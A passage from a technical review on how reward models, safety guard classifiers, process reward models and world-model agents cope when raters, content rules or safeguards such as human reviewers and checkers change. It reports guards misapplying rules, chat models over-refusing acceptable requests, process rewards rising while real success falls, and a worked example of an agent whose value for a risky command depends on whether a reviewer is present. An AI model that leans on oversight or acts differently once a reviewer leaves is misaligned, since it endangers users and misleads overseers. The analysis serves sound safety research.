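| The most informative from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the differences were similar, almost all the benefit came from using more than one set of dynamics, and choosing them carefully added little. When the differences were uneven, using each set in turn wasted many demonstrations on dynamics that revealed nearly the same things. The version that skipped the initial phase did best in practice, although the guarantee doesn't cover it.

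In a second experiment, a simulated expert navigated mazes with three possible goals. A learner that chose the most informative mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal, because an expert that wanders at random there shows no preference among the places it can still reach. The experts in all these tests were simulated and followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and the method has so far worked only in small worlds where the learner knows the transition probabilities.

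## Do language-model reward models hold up when the judges or the rules change?

The experts in those simulations had one fixed reward and always followed the assumed choice rule, but human raters are less consistent. A company fits its reward model to verdicts from particular people, who answered a particular question under particular guidelines, and it may later change the people, the question or the guidelines. Some reward models also score unfinished work by how often another model completes it correctly, and the company may replace that model too. Researchers have tested all of these changes, some only lightly. The studies measure what happens when the judging changes, but none switched a working safeguard, such as a reviewer or a backup, on or off, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of losing protection.

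### New judges

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the reward models behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on raters whose judgments were not in the training data. They divided the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and about 70% of those made by raters in the fifth. The loss is small, but OpenAI had recruited all the raters for the same job, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of a different kind of rater.

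Testing a reward model on a left-out group of raters would miss any mistake that all the groups share. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe raters who ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. If raters in every group share this preference, a reward model that copies it will predict the left-out group's rankings well.

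The same people may also judge differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to cover this. If a rater in state $s$ gives answer $y$ a score of $r(y \mid s)$, the reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1 \mid s)-r(y_2 \mid s))}}\right]$$

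If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, they only add noise, which more data reduces. More data doesn't help when most raters are in a shifted state for a long time.

A belief about safeguards could act as such a state. In the earlier example, judges pick the risky command about 96% of the time if they expect a reviewer and 0.25% of the time if they know the reviewer has left. If each group gives half the verdicts, the risky command wins 48% of comparisons. The fitted scores then differ by only 0.07, so the judges look almost indifferent, although each has a strong preference. If three quarters of the verdicts come from judges who expect the reviewer, the risky command scores almost a point higher than the safe one. The learned preference depends on how many judges hold each belief, and the company may never have asked them what they believe.

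Some developers take their labels from a weaker model instead of from people. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong models on such labels and found that the resulting reward models could do well on the kind of data they were trained on but fail on other preference datasets. They suspect that training pulls the strong model towards features peculiar to the original data, and their own training method improved transfer to other datasets. Preference datasets differ in their topics as well as their judges, so this failure can't be attributed to the judges alone.

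### New questions and instructions

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept people's goals fixed and changed how they were asked. Participants compared clips from a delivery game like the one Knox and colleagues used earlier. The researchers tried to steer some participants towards judging by partial return, the reward earned within the clip, and others towards judging by regret, the quality of the decisions.

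In one experiment, the researchers showed each clip with its partial return or its regret beside it, but didn't tell participants to use the number. About 40 people took part in each condition. In other experiments, the researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities, then tested them in the same game or in an unfamiliar one with a spaceship. The smallest change was to reword the question "Which path do you prefer?" Nine people instead saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

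| What changed | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| A number beside each clip | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, unfamiliar game | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Wording of the question | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

The one clear failure probably happened because people found regret tiring to calculate and then had to learn a second game, and because the untrained group already judged mostly by regret, which left less room for a shift.

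The effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" because they wanted people to weigh where the van ended up. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which depends on the decision to enter the tunnel rather than its result.

These shifts also affected the rewards that an algorithm learned from the answers. In most comparisons, rewards learned from steered answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from ordinary answers, provided the algorithm assumed that people judged in the way they had been steered to. Training people to use partial return in the original game made the learned rewards worse.

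A reward model fitted to people's answers to one question may therefore predict poorly how the same people would answer another, even though what they want has not changed. It is unclear how large this effect is for language models. The groups were small, and most language-model training compares single complete answers, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the different ways of judging to agree. They expect the choice of question to matter more as models take on longer tasks. They also cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system.

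They suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both results and decisions. People who judge results can tell a developer that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and people who judge decisions can add that buying the ticket was a mistake. In the reviewed-command example, asking people about results could supply the missing figure for how much worse a missed failure is than a caught one.

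### New content rules

When a company rewrites its guidelines, it changes which answers are correct. If it now permits a kind of request that it used to forbid, old verdicts in favour of refusing are wrong, even if the raters were careful. Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, say they developed their method partly because safety data goes out of date as guidelines change, and relabelling it is slow and expensive.

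Their method leaves the ordinary reward model in place and adds a correction based on written rules. They break the rules into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. For a prompt $p$ and an answer $c$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

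where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the old reward model's score. The rules determine which of two answers is better, and the developer fits the weights $w_i$ to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

This penalty disappears once the better answer scores at least one point higher. Suppose an outdated reward model scores a refusal 1.5 points above a helpful answer that the new rules allow. To avoid the penalty, the rule terms must favour the helpful answer by 2.5 points, 1.5 to close the gap and 1 for the margin. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, but they are right only for the reward model they were fitted to.

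Mu and colleagues trained large chat models on three kinds of reward. Researchers who knew the rules well then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
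| Helpfulness data and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, and tuning the grader took 518 hand-labelled answers. Mu and colleagues also used a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which is closer to a real change of guidelines. A chat model trained with it refused too many acceptable requests. Adding the rule terms to the reward reduced these refusals by about 10 percentage points and made unsafe answers rarer. The evaluation used the same yes-or-no statements as the reward, though on different prompts, so it may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

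Mu and colleagues' first attempt with human labels shows how sensitive a reward model can be to the mix of its data. The resulting chat model refused every acceptable request in the test. Only a third of the acceptable requests in the data had a refusal as an example of a bad answer, and refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. They corrected it by replacing some of the poor answers with refusals, and the human-label results in the table come from the corrected version.

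Written rules depend on an accurate grader, and accuracy on the yes-or-no statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. The approach suits rules that a grader can check one statement at a time, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to qualities such as how good an essay is. The chat model also still needs another round of training whenever the rules change, because it learned its behavior from the old total reward.

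### Guards that read the rule

A guard, a classifier that screens requests and answers while a system is in use, can avoid retraining when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional guard infers the rule from thousands of labelled examples without being given the written text, so a new rule requires new training. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive the written rule together with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to change rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

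A model that is given a rule may still apply it incorrectly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several rules at once and had to be right about all of them. The larger safeguard model did this on 46.3% of the test items, the smaller one on 43.6% and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. The ordinary models underlying the safeguard models scored about 32%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It also runs small, fast classifiers first to select content for Safety Reasoner, because reasoning takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total.

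*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for this comparison. Its guard was trained on a policy covering 14 kinds of harm and gets no written rules as input, while the other models in the table received the same policy as text. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100% is perfect. The "caught" columns give the share of harmful items each model finds when it may flag at most 5% of safe ones.

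| Guard | F1, requests | F1, answers | Caught, requests | Caught, answers | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (rule trained in) | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 81.3% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 10.0 |

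The rule-reading models do especially badly under the 5% limit because nearly all their verdicts are close to certain. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also removes many true ones.

This is the best case for a trained-in rule, since Iris's makers wrote both the policy and the test, and the policy never changed. Iris's advantage shrank on public tests that other groups built around their own policies. Iris averaged an F1 of 0.82 on requests with the original labels, and 0.94 after Ovalle and colleagues removed the 16% of items whose labels conflicted with Iris's policy. GLM, which was given Iris's policy, went from 0.78 to 0.94. Much of each model's apparent error on the original labels was therefore due to differences between the policies. A team that wanted to follow one of the other policies could give GLM the new text, but would have to retrain Iris, which was trained on about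 60,000 labelled conversations and 107,000 more that a larger model had scored.

### Do rule-reading guards follow the rule?

A guard model may be given a rule and still judge by what it learned in training. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking conversations that broke one or more rules on a list, deleting only the broken rules, and checking whether the verdict changed to safe, as it should. The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first. It changed in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply rules supplied by the user. Changing only the order of the rules reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

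When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, all three models labeled almost everything safe. A developer who tested a guard only by removing all its rules would conclude that it depends on them properly. These tests removed only the text of rules, so they don't show how a guard would respond if a backup or a human reviewer were removed.

Image guards have the same difficulty. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 265 images, nearly all of which appear both under rules that permit them and under rules that forbid them. A rule for medical education, for example, may allow nudity that a family site blocks. The main score, out of 100, measures whether a model correctly changes its verdict when the rule changes. Llama Guard 4, a widely used specialised guard, scored 1.6, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-35B's score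 from 18.6 to 29.8 but increased its time per image from 0.12 to 13 seconds.

Song and colleagues then trained their own guard on matched pairs, each with the same image under a forbidding rule and a permitting one. If $s^{+}$ is the guard's score for "unsafe" under the forbidding rule and $s^{-}$ its score under the permitting rule, training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s^{+} - s^{-})\big)$$

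so the scores must differ by at least a margin $m$. The image can't explain the difference, which forces the guard to use the rule. Their larger model scored 72.1 and took 0.16 seconds per image. Its accuracy was still 86.3% for the families of rules it had trained on and 69.9% for new ones, while people reached 88% and 90%. Training on varied rules improved the response to a rule change but left a large gap for unfamiliar rules.

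Specialised training can make a guard model harder to adapt to new rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under its moderation policy. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model it was built from had 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given the full policy. Only about 27 of these posts broke the rules, so the figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is consistent with DynaGuard's poor result.

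The best general model in the Bluesky study scored 0.60 when it read the policy and 0.59 when it saw past moderation decisions instead. Using past decisions cost about three times as much, though, and like preference data, they still reflect the old rule after a rule change.

A company that already has a trained guard can try to correct its verdicts with a separate check. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a guard's internal activity to estimate whether its verdict is right under the company's own policy. This improved agreement with the policy for all three guards tested, on both datasets, with average gains of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points.

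### A new model to finish the work

A process reward model scores each step of a solution and not just the final answer. Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers often let a model supply them. They stop a solution after step $t$, have a model with policy $\pi$ finish it $K$ times, and count how many of the final answers are correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two versions of the label. If $z_k$ is 1 when attempt $k$ ends correctly and 0 otherwise, then

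$$\hat{y}^{\,\text{soft}}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k, \qquad \hat{y}^{\,\text{hard}}_t = \max_k z_k$$

The soft label is the share of correct finishes, and the hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds.

Soft and hard labels for a proof step both depend on which model completes the proof. Suppose a strong model completes the proof correctly from that step 80% of the time and a weak model 30% of the time. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so with many attempts it approaches 0.8 for the strong model and 0.3 for the weak one. The hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds. With four attempts, it is almost always 1 for the strong model and is 1 about 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$) for the weak one.

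An early version of the method, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), treated this as a question of label quality. Larger finishing models gave better labels, and when a 70-billion-parameter model made four attempts per step, 86% of the hard labels for school mathematics problems were correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that such labels measure the chance of future success, which is what a value function predicts, rather than whether a step is correct. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, while a weak one may fail after a correct step. The process reward model therefore depends on policy and dynamics just as a critic does, even though developers use it to judge the reasoning.

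*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the resulting errors. Let $\pi_1$ be the model that finished the training examples, $\pi_2$ the model in use, and $q^{\pi}$ the true chance that model $\pi$ finishes correctly from a given step. If the process reward model predicts $\hat r$, then

$$\hat r - q^{\pi_2} = \big(\hat r - q^{\pi_1}\big) + \big(q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}\big)$$

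Suppose a value model trained on labels from the strong model predicts 0.85 for the half-written proof, but the weak model will now finish it. The prediction is 0.05 too high for the strong model, and switching to the weak model adds another 0.5, for a total error of 0.55. More training examples from the strong model can reduce only the 0.05 error.

The finishing model also changes when developers train it. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent trained against a process reward model that was itself trained on 10,000 of the agent's earlier runs. The process reward rose throughout training, while the agent's real success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to too little data and to the agent's behaviour moving too far from those runs. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores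 rose together. The paper's procedure therefore collects new runs from the improved agent, fits a new process reward model to them, and repeats.

The same equation also applies when a safeguard is removed, if $q$ depends on the oversight regime as well as on the model. Suppose a checking program lets the strong model correct its mistakes, and without it the model finishes only 60% of such proofs. A process reward model trained on runs with the checker would overestimate the probability of success by about 0.2, although the strong model and the half-written proof are the same. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing process reward models on work by the model they will guide, because good accuracy on a fixed test set may not carry over. Such a test would reveal the overestimate only if the developer also switched the checker off and compared the predicted success rate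 with the actual one.

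## Do agents that learn a world model adapt to changed safeguards?

A process reward model combines the task, the finishing model and any checking program into one number. Some agents instead learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and calculate values from those predictions. If a safeguard changes, such an agent could in principle correct only the one prediction that depends on it and then recalculate its values. Several of the best-known agents of this kind could not do this until researchers modified them, even when only a small part of their environment had changed.

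### Recalculating a value from its parts

In the reviewed-command example, a clean run is worth 10, a caught failure 8 and a missed failure −90. A model-free agent stores only the command's average value under review, 9.31. A model-based agent stores the chance of each step and the reward for each outcome. An intermediate kind of agent stores how often each outcome eventually follows the command, but not the steps that lead there. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains this intermediate method, the successor representation. If rewards depend only on the state, its formula is

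$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,s')\, R(s')$$

where $M^{\pi}(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ after starting in $s$. For the risky command under review, the sum is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.095 \times 8 + 0.005 \times (-90) = 9.31$.

Suppose the agent now practises on jobs where the command has already failed, so it finds out what has changed without running the command again. In one case, the company has raised the penalty for a caught failure from 2 to 50. In the other, the reviewer has left. The table gives the value each agent then assigns to the command.

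| Agent | Higher penalty | Reviewer gone |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| Successor representation | 4.75 | 9.31 |
| Model-based | 4.75 | 0 |
| True value | 4.75 | 0 |

The model-free agent learns that failures have become worse, but its value for the command stays the same until it runs the command again. The successor representation adapts to the new penalty because it stores rewards separately. It doesn't adapt to the reviewer's departure, because its figures of 0.095 and 0.005 already include her catch rate. An agent that uses a successor representation could therefore adjust when a monitor changes its point deductions, but not when a reviewer or a backup is lost.

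### How people cope with the same changes

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to study how people learn. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task. People first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures. Either swap reverses the correct choice, so someone who stored each step separately should handle both equally well. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people struggled with changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts. They also struggled when a new reward appeared somewhere they previously had little reason to go.

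Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave 520 people a longer version of the task, set in a virtual bar or apartment. In each condition, people made 24 trips from the start, then nine from partway along, then five test choices from the start. Their choices couldn't be explained by a standard model-based learner, a model-free one or a mixture of the two. A form of successor representation that assumes random movement probably explains them best, although people may instead use a model-based method that updates rewards faster than transitions. Under either explanation, people adjust more easily to a new reward than to a new sequence of events. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, partly because the ordinary successor representation produced the expected pattern in simulations only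 when it heavily discounted later rewards.

### Models that only have to predict values

DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. Its learned world model predicts rewards, values and the moves the program is likely to choose, but not the next board position. This saves effort, because the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, analyse when such a model is good enough. Let $v_\pi$ be the true value function of policy $\pi$ and $\tilde v_\pi$ the one calculated from the model. The model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

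$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

The model may be wrong about everything else. In one of their tests, an agent moved around four rooms and could not move diagonally. A value-equivalent model of these rooms contained many diagonal moves, but its errors cancelled out, so all the values were right.

Grimm and colleagues prove that if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it. They also show, under simplifying assumptions, that MuZero's training limits the error only for the policy that gathers its data. When they also trained the model on values from stored earlier policies, MuZero's typical score on 57 Atari games improved slightly.

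Even a model that is value equivalent for every policy can give wrong values after a safeguard changes, because the guarantee covers only the environment to which the developer fitted the model. For example, a model might treat the risky command as always yielding exactly 9.31. While the reviewer is present, this model gives the right value for any mixture of safe and risky commands. But it contains no failures and no reviewer, so it has no catch rate to correct when she leaves.

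He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate MuZero's model is for policies other than the one that gathered its data. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Even for the policy that gathered the data, the model's predictions were nearly exact only a short way ahead, and the errors grew as it predicted further, up to five or ten steps.

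They then listed every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, and compared the predicted rewards with the true ones. The model's error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In another test, they used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the agents learned later. The pattern was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because the test looked only five steps ahead.

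These errors limited how much MuZero could gain from planning. MuZero normally directs its search towards moves it already favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and let it search freely with its learned model, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much worse than with a perfect model. The guidance therefore also kept the search among actions for which the model was fairly accurate.

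This could cause trouble after the safeguards change. While a reviewer catches mistakes, an agent may stop using a slow but careful procedure. MuZero's model would then be least reliable for that procedure, which the agent needs once the reviewer leaves. The environment stayed the same in these tests, so a real change would add further errors. The results cover only MuZero in three deterministic games, and He and colleagues warn against applying them directly to other kinds of world model.

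### A change in one corner of the world

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test of local change adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two goals at opposite ends. In the first phase, goal A pays 4 and goal B pays 2, so from most places the agent should head for A. In the second phase A pays only 1, but the agent trains only in a small zone around A that it can't leave. In the third phase it can start anywhere. An agent that correctly combines the new reward with its older knowledge should head for B as soon as the third phase begins. The LoCA regret counts the training steps that the agent still needs, weighted by the share of test runs in which it fails to reach B.

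An agent with a simple table of one-step predictions and thorough planning had a regret of zero. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried models that predict several steps ahead at once, with less thorough planning. The results table gives the regret in thousands of steps, first for agents that learned the changed task from scratch and then for agents that had gone through the first two phases.

| Steps predicted at once | From scratch | After the first two phases |
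|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Predicting more steps ahead at once helped agents learn a single task but made it harder for them to adapt. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in between, so the model had learned predictions based on the old policy.

MuZero did better than Sarsa, a model-free agent, but did not pass the test. In a version of Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, MuZero's lowest regret was 2.2, compared with 7.3 for Sarsa.

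Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent passes if its score, averaged over starting points throughout the environment, is close to the best possible in both of the first two phases. They tested PlaNet, which plans with its world model whenever it acts, and DreamerV2, which trains its policy on experience simulated by its world model. Both agents controlled a jointed arm from camera images. They learned the first task well but failed in the second phase.

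The cause was largely the stored experience the world models trained on. When DreamerV2 kept all its old data, records of A giving a reward of 4 outnumbered the new ones, and its model kept overestimating A's reward. When Wan and colleagues cleared the data at the change, the model learned the correct reward for A but forgot the rewards everywhere else, including at B. A developer who deletes all records from before a reviewer's departure could cause the same kind of forgetting.

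Their simplest experiment shows why good performance before a change is weak evidence that an agent will adapt. Three agents with small tables as world models learned the first task equally well, but only one adapted to the second. The other two revised only part of what they had learned, so they wandered back and forth and mostly earned nothing. Model-free Sarsa, which didn't change its behavior, did better than those two because it kept going to A and collecting a reward of 1.

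### Forgetting stale data and separate models

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which data the agent forgets. A standard replay buffer deletes its oldest record when it is full. When a new record arrives in the modified buffer, it replaces the oldest record from the same neighbourhood, once that neighbourhood holds enough records. New visits to A therefore replace old visits to A, while records from the rest of the environment remain. The agent learns which states are neighbours from random exploration at the start of training.

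With this memory, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent all passed the test. In the arm task, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at A with a large standard memory and the correct value, about 1, with the new memory. In Mountain Car, the simpler agent needed about 30,000 records, while the best standard memory held 4.5 million and failed. In a small grid world, agents with large standard memories came close to the best score for a while after the change and then got worse as they lost their older records, so a single check soon after the change would have missed the decline.

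Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the agent separate models for different regions. The agent groups states by their rewards, and in every run this produced one region around A, one around B and one for everything else. When the agent observes a reward that doesn't fit its past experience, it clears the old data for that region and retrains only that region's model. It adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting. Keeping three full models tripled the memory and computing time, but a version that shares most of the network and separates only the reward predictions needed about as much of both as a standard agent.

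Both repairs have been tested mainly on changes in reward, which correspond to a monitor deducting a different number of points. They may work less well when the agent loses a reviewer or backup. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that a change in dynamics can also change the distances between states, so the agent would need to keep relearning which states are neighbours. In the version for PlaNet and DreamerV2, the memory erases outdated rewards but can keep the transitions recorded with them, so a model could keep learning from recoveries that relied on a discontinued backup.

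Alver and colleagues also ran a test in which the dynamics changed as well. In the second phase, actions in the zone around A began to slip 20% of the time. Their agents still passed. However, the agent can't leave that zone, and from outside it B was the better goal whether or not actions slipped there. An agent could therefore pass without learning anything about the new dynamics, and the version that uses less compute freezes the part of its network that predicts the dynamics.

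The agent's change detection could also fail when a reviewer leaves. Missed failures, which have a reward of −90, occur in 0.5% of jobs while she is there and in 10% after she leaves. None of the rewards is new, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar rewards might never detect the change.

### Newer agents and changed dynamics

*Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) changes the dynamics directly by altering a car's handling. After the change, an agent based on DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, planned actions that no longer suited the car, and the car left the road. An agent that modelled the vehicle's dynamics separately from its surroundings stayed on the road and reached its destination. Its predictions were generally less accurate than DreamerV3's but deteriorated little after the change, so choosing the model with the smaller prediction error would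 have meant choosing the less robust one.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) adds a change detector to DreamerV3. The agent tracks its own prediction error and adds up how far recent errors exceed their usual level. When the total passes a threshold, the agent discards old data but keeps the part of its network that interprets observations, and the world model refits to the new dynamics. The detector responds only to abrupt changes, because it compares errors with a moving average of recent errors, which rises with them if the change is gradual. It might therefore detect a reviewer's sudden departure but miss a slow weekly decline in a reviewer's catch rate.

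In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent with a world model needed about 40,000 further training steps to adapt from a simulated model car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics. That much training is practical for a model car, but 10,000 unreviewed commands would include about a thousand failures.

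An agent could adapt much faster if it stored the catch rate separately and considered the possibility that the reviewer had left. While she is there, she misses two failures in a row only once in 400 times. If the agent starts with a 1% probability that she has left, two missed failures raise it to about 80%, and the agent's value for the risky command drops to about 1.8, well below the safe command's 6. Two failures take about 20 jobs on average, while a critic that moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new result would need about 44 jobs to switch to the safe command. The separate model therefore roughly halves the number of accidents in this example. The agent can avoid them altogether only if somebody tells it that the reviewer is leaving. It can then recalculate at once, but the critic has no way to use that information.

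It is uncertain whether current agents can revise only the relations that have changed while preserving those that remain valid. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of agents that keep learning as their environment changes, cites small navigation experiments in which a simple world-model agent adapted. It finds that the work on larger world models doesn't establish whether agents that use them can make this kind of correction.

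### Economies with changed rules

Macroeconomists have long built models with separate parts, although they dispute how stable those parts are. Their standard structural model, the DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, derives how an economy evolves from the decisions of households and firms. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) uses such models to test learned models. Its benchmark, DSGE-Gym, simulates eight economies in which a researcher can change the government's rule and calculate the exact effects.

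Xu restates the Lucas critique as a proposition about world models. Let $x$ be the state of the economy, $\varepsilon$ random shocks, and $\pi_\psi(x)$ the government's action under a rule with parameters $\psi$. Suppose the next state is

$$\Gamma_\psi(x,\varepsilon) = G\big(x,\, \pi_\psi(x),\, \varepsilon;\, \theta\big)$$

where the tastes and technology in $\theta$ don't depend on the rule. A model that has learned $G$ can predict the effect of a new rule $\psi'$ by substituting $\pi_{\psi'}$. A model that has learned only the combined relation $\Gamma_\psi$ is wrong by

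$$\big\|\, G(x,\, \pi_{\psi'}(x),\, \varepsilon;\, \theta) - \Gamma_\psi(x,\varepsilon)\, \big\|$$

For the risky command, $G$ would take the catch rate as an input, while a model of the combined relation would store only 9.31.

Xu limits the proposition to quantities that past decisions have already fixed, such as the stock of machines, for which substitution works exactly. Prices and spending also depend on what people expect the government to do later, so $G$ changes with the rule, and the economist has to solve the whole model again. A safeguard that works by deterring people, like the guards at Fort Knox, raises the same difficulty.

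Xu trained neural networks to predict the next quarter of a simulated economy from the current quarter and the coming shocks. He scaled the errors so that 1 roughly equals the normal variation of the data. Under ordinary conditions, the errors in the main example were at most about 0.08. When he made the shocks five times larger, the most flexible networks had errors of 3.3 to 3.8.

He then trained the same networks on an equal number of simulated quarters that covered large shocks and a range of government rules. The table shows how this affected the errors that one network, a transformer, made after a rule change.

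| Economy and changed rule | Trained under the old rule | Trained under varied conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Unemployment, benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Climate, carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| New firms, cost of entry | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Sticky prices, interest rates | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two types of household, taxes | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two countries, interest rates | 0.18 | 0.18 |
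| Euro area and United States, interest rates | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Xu's summary gives an improvement of 10 to 280 times for the first four economies. His detailed results range more widely, from about 9 times to more than 600 times for a simple linear model in the economy with new firms. In these four economies, the new rule moved the economy into states that the old data did not cover. Cheaper entry, for example, raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. In most of the other economies, the new rule made the economy more stable and kept it in states that the old data covered, so the old model remained fairly accurate and wider training helped little or made it worse. This suggests that a world model may work better when a safeguard is tightened than when one is removed, since removal is more likely to produce states missing from the data.

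The large improvements are weaker evidence than they look, because the same economic model generates the training data and the correct answers. If real households behave differently from those in the model, the network will learn the model's mistakes and the test will count them as correct. Xu also tested only rules within the range covered by the varied training, so the networks did not have to extrapolate. And he did not compare this training with equally varied data from a source without economic structure, so the benefit may come from the variety alone. He acknowledges all three limits.

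One of his negative results shows how much the quality of the structural model matters. Under large shocks, a linear approximation to the true equations had an error of about 0.80, while an ordinary small network trained only on normal data had an error of 0.37. A developer who wants to simulate unreviewed failures faces the same risk. If the simulator misjudges the damage from a missed failure, training on more simulated failures will make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

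### What broad adaptation requires

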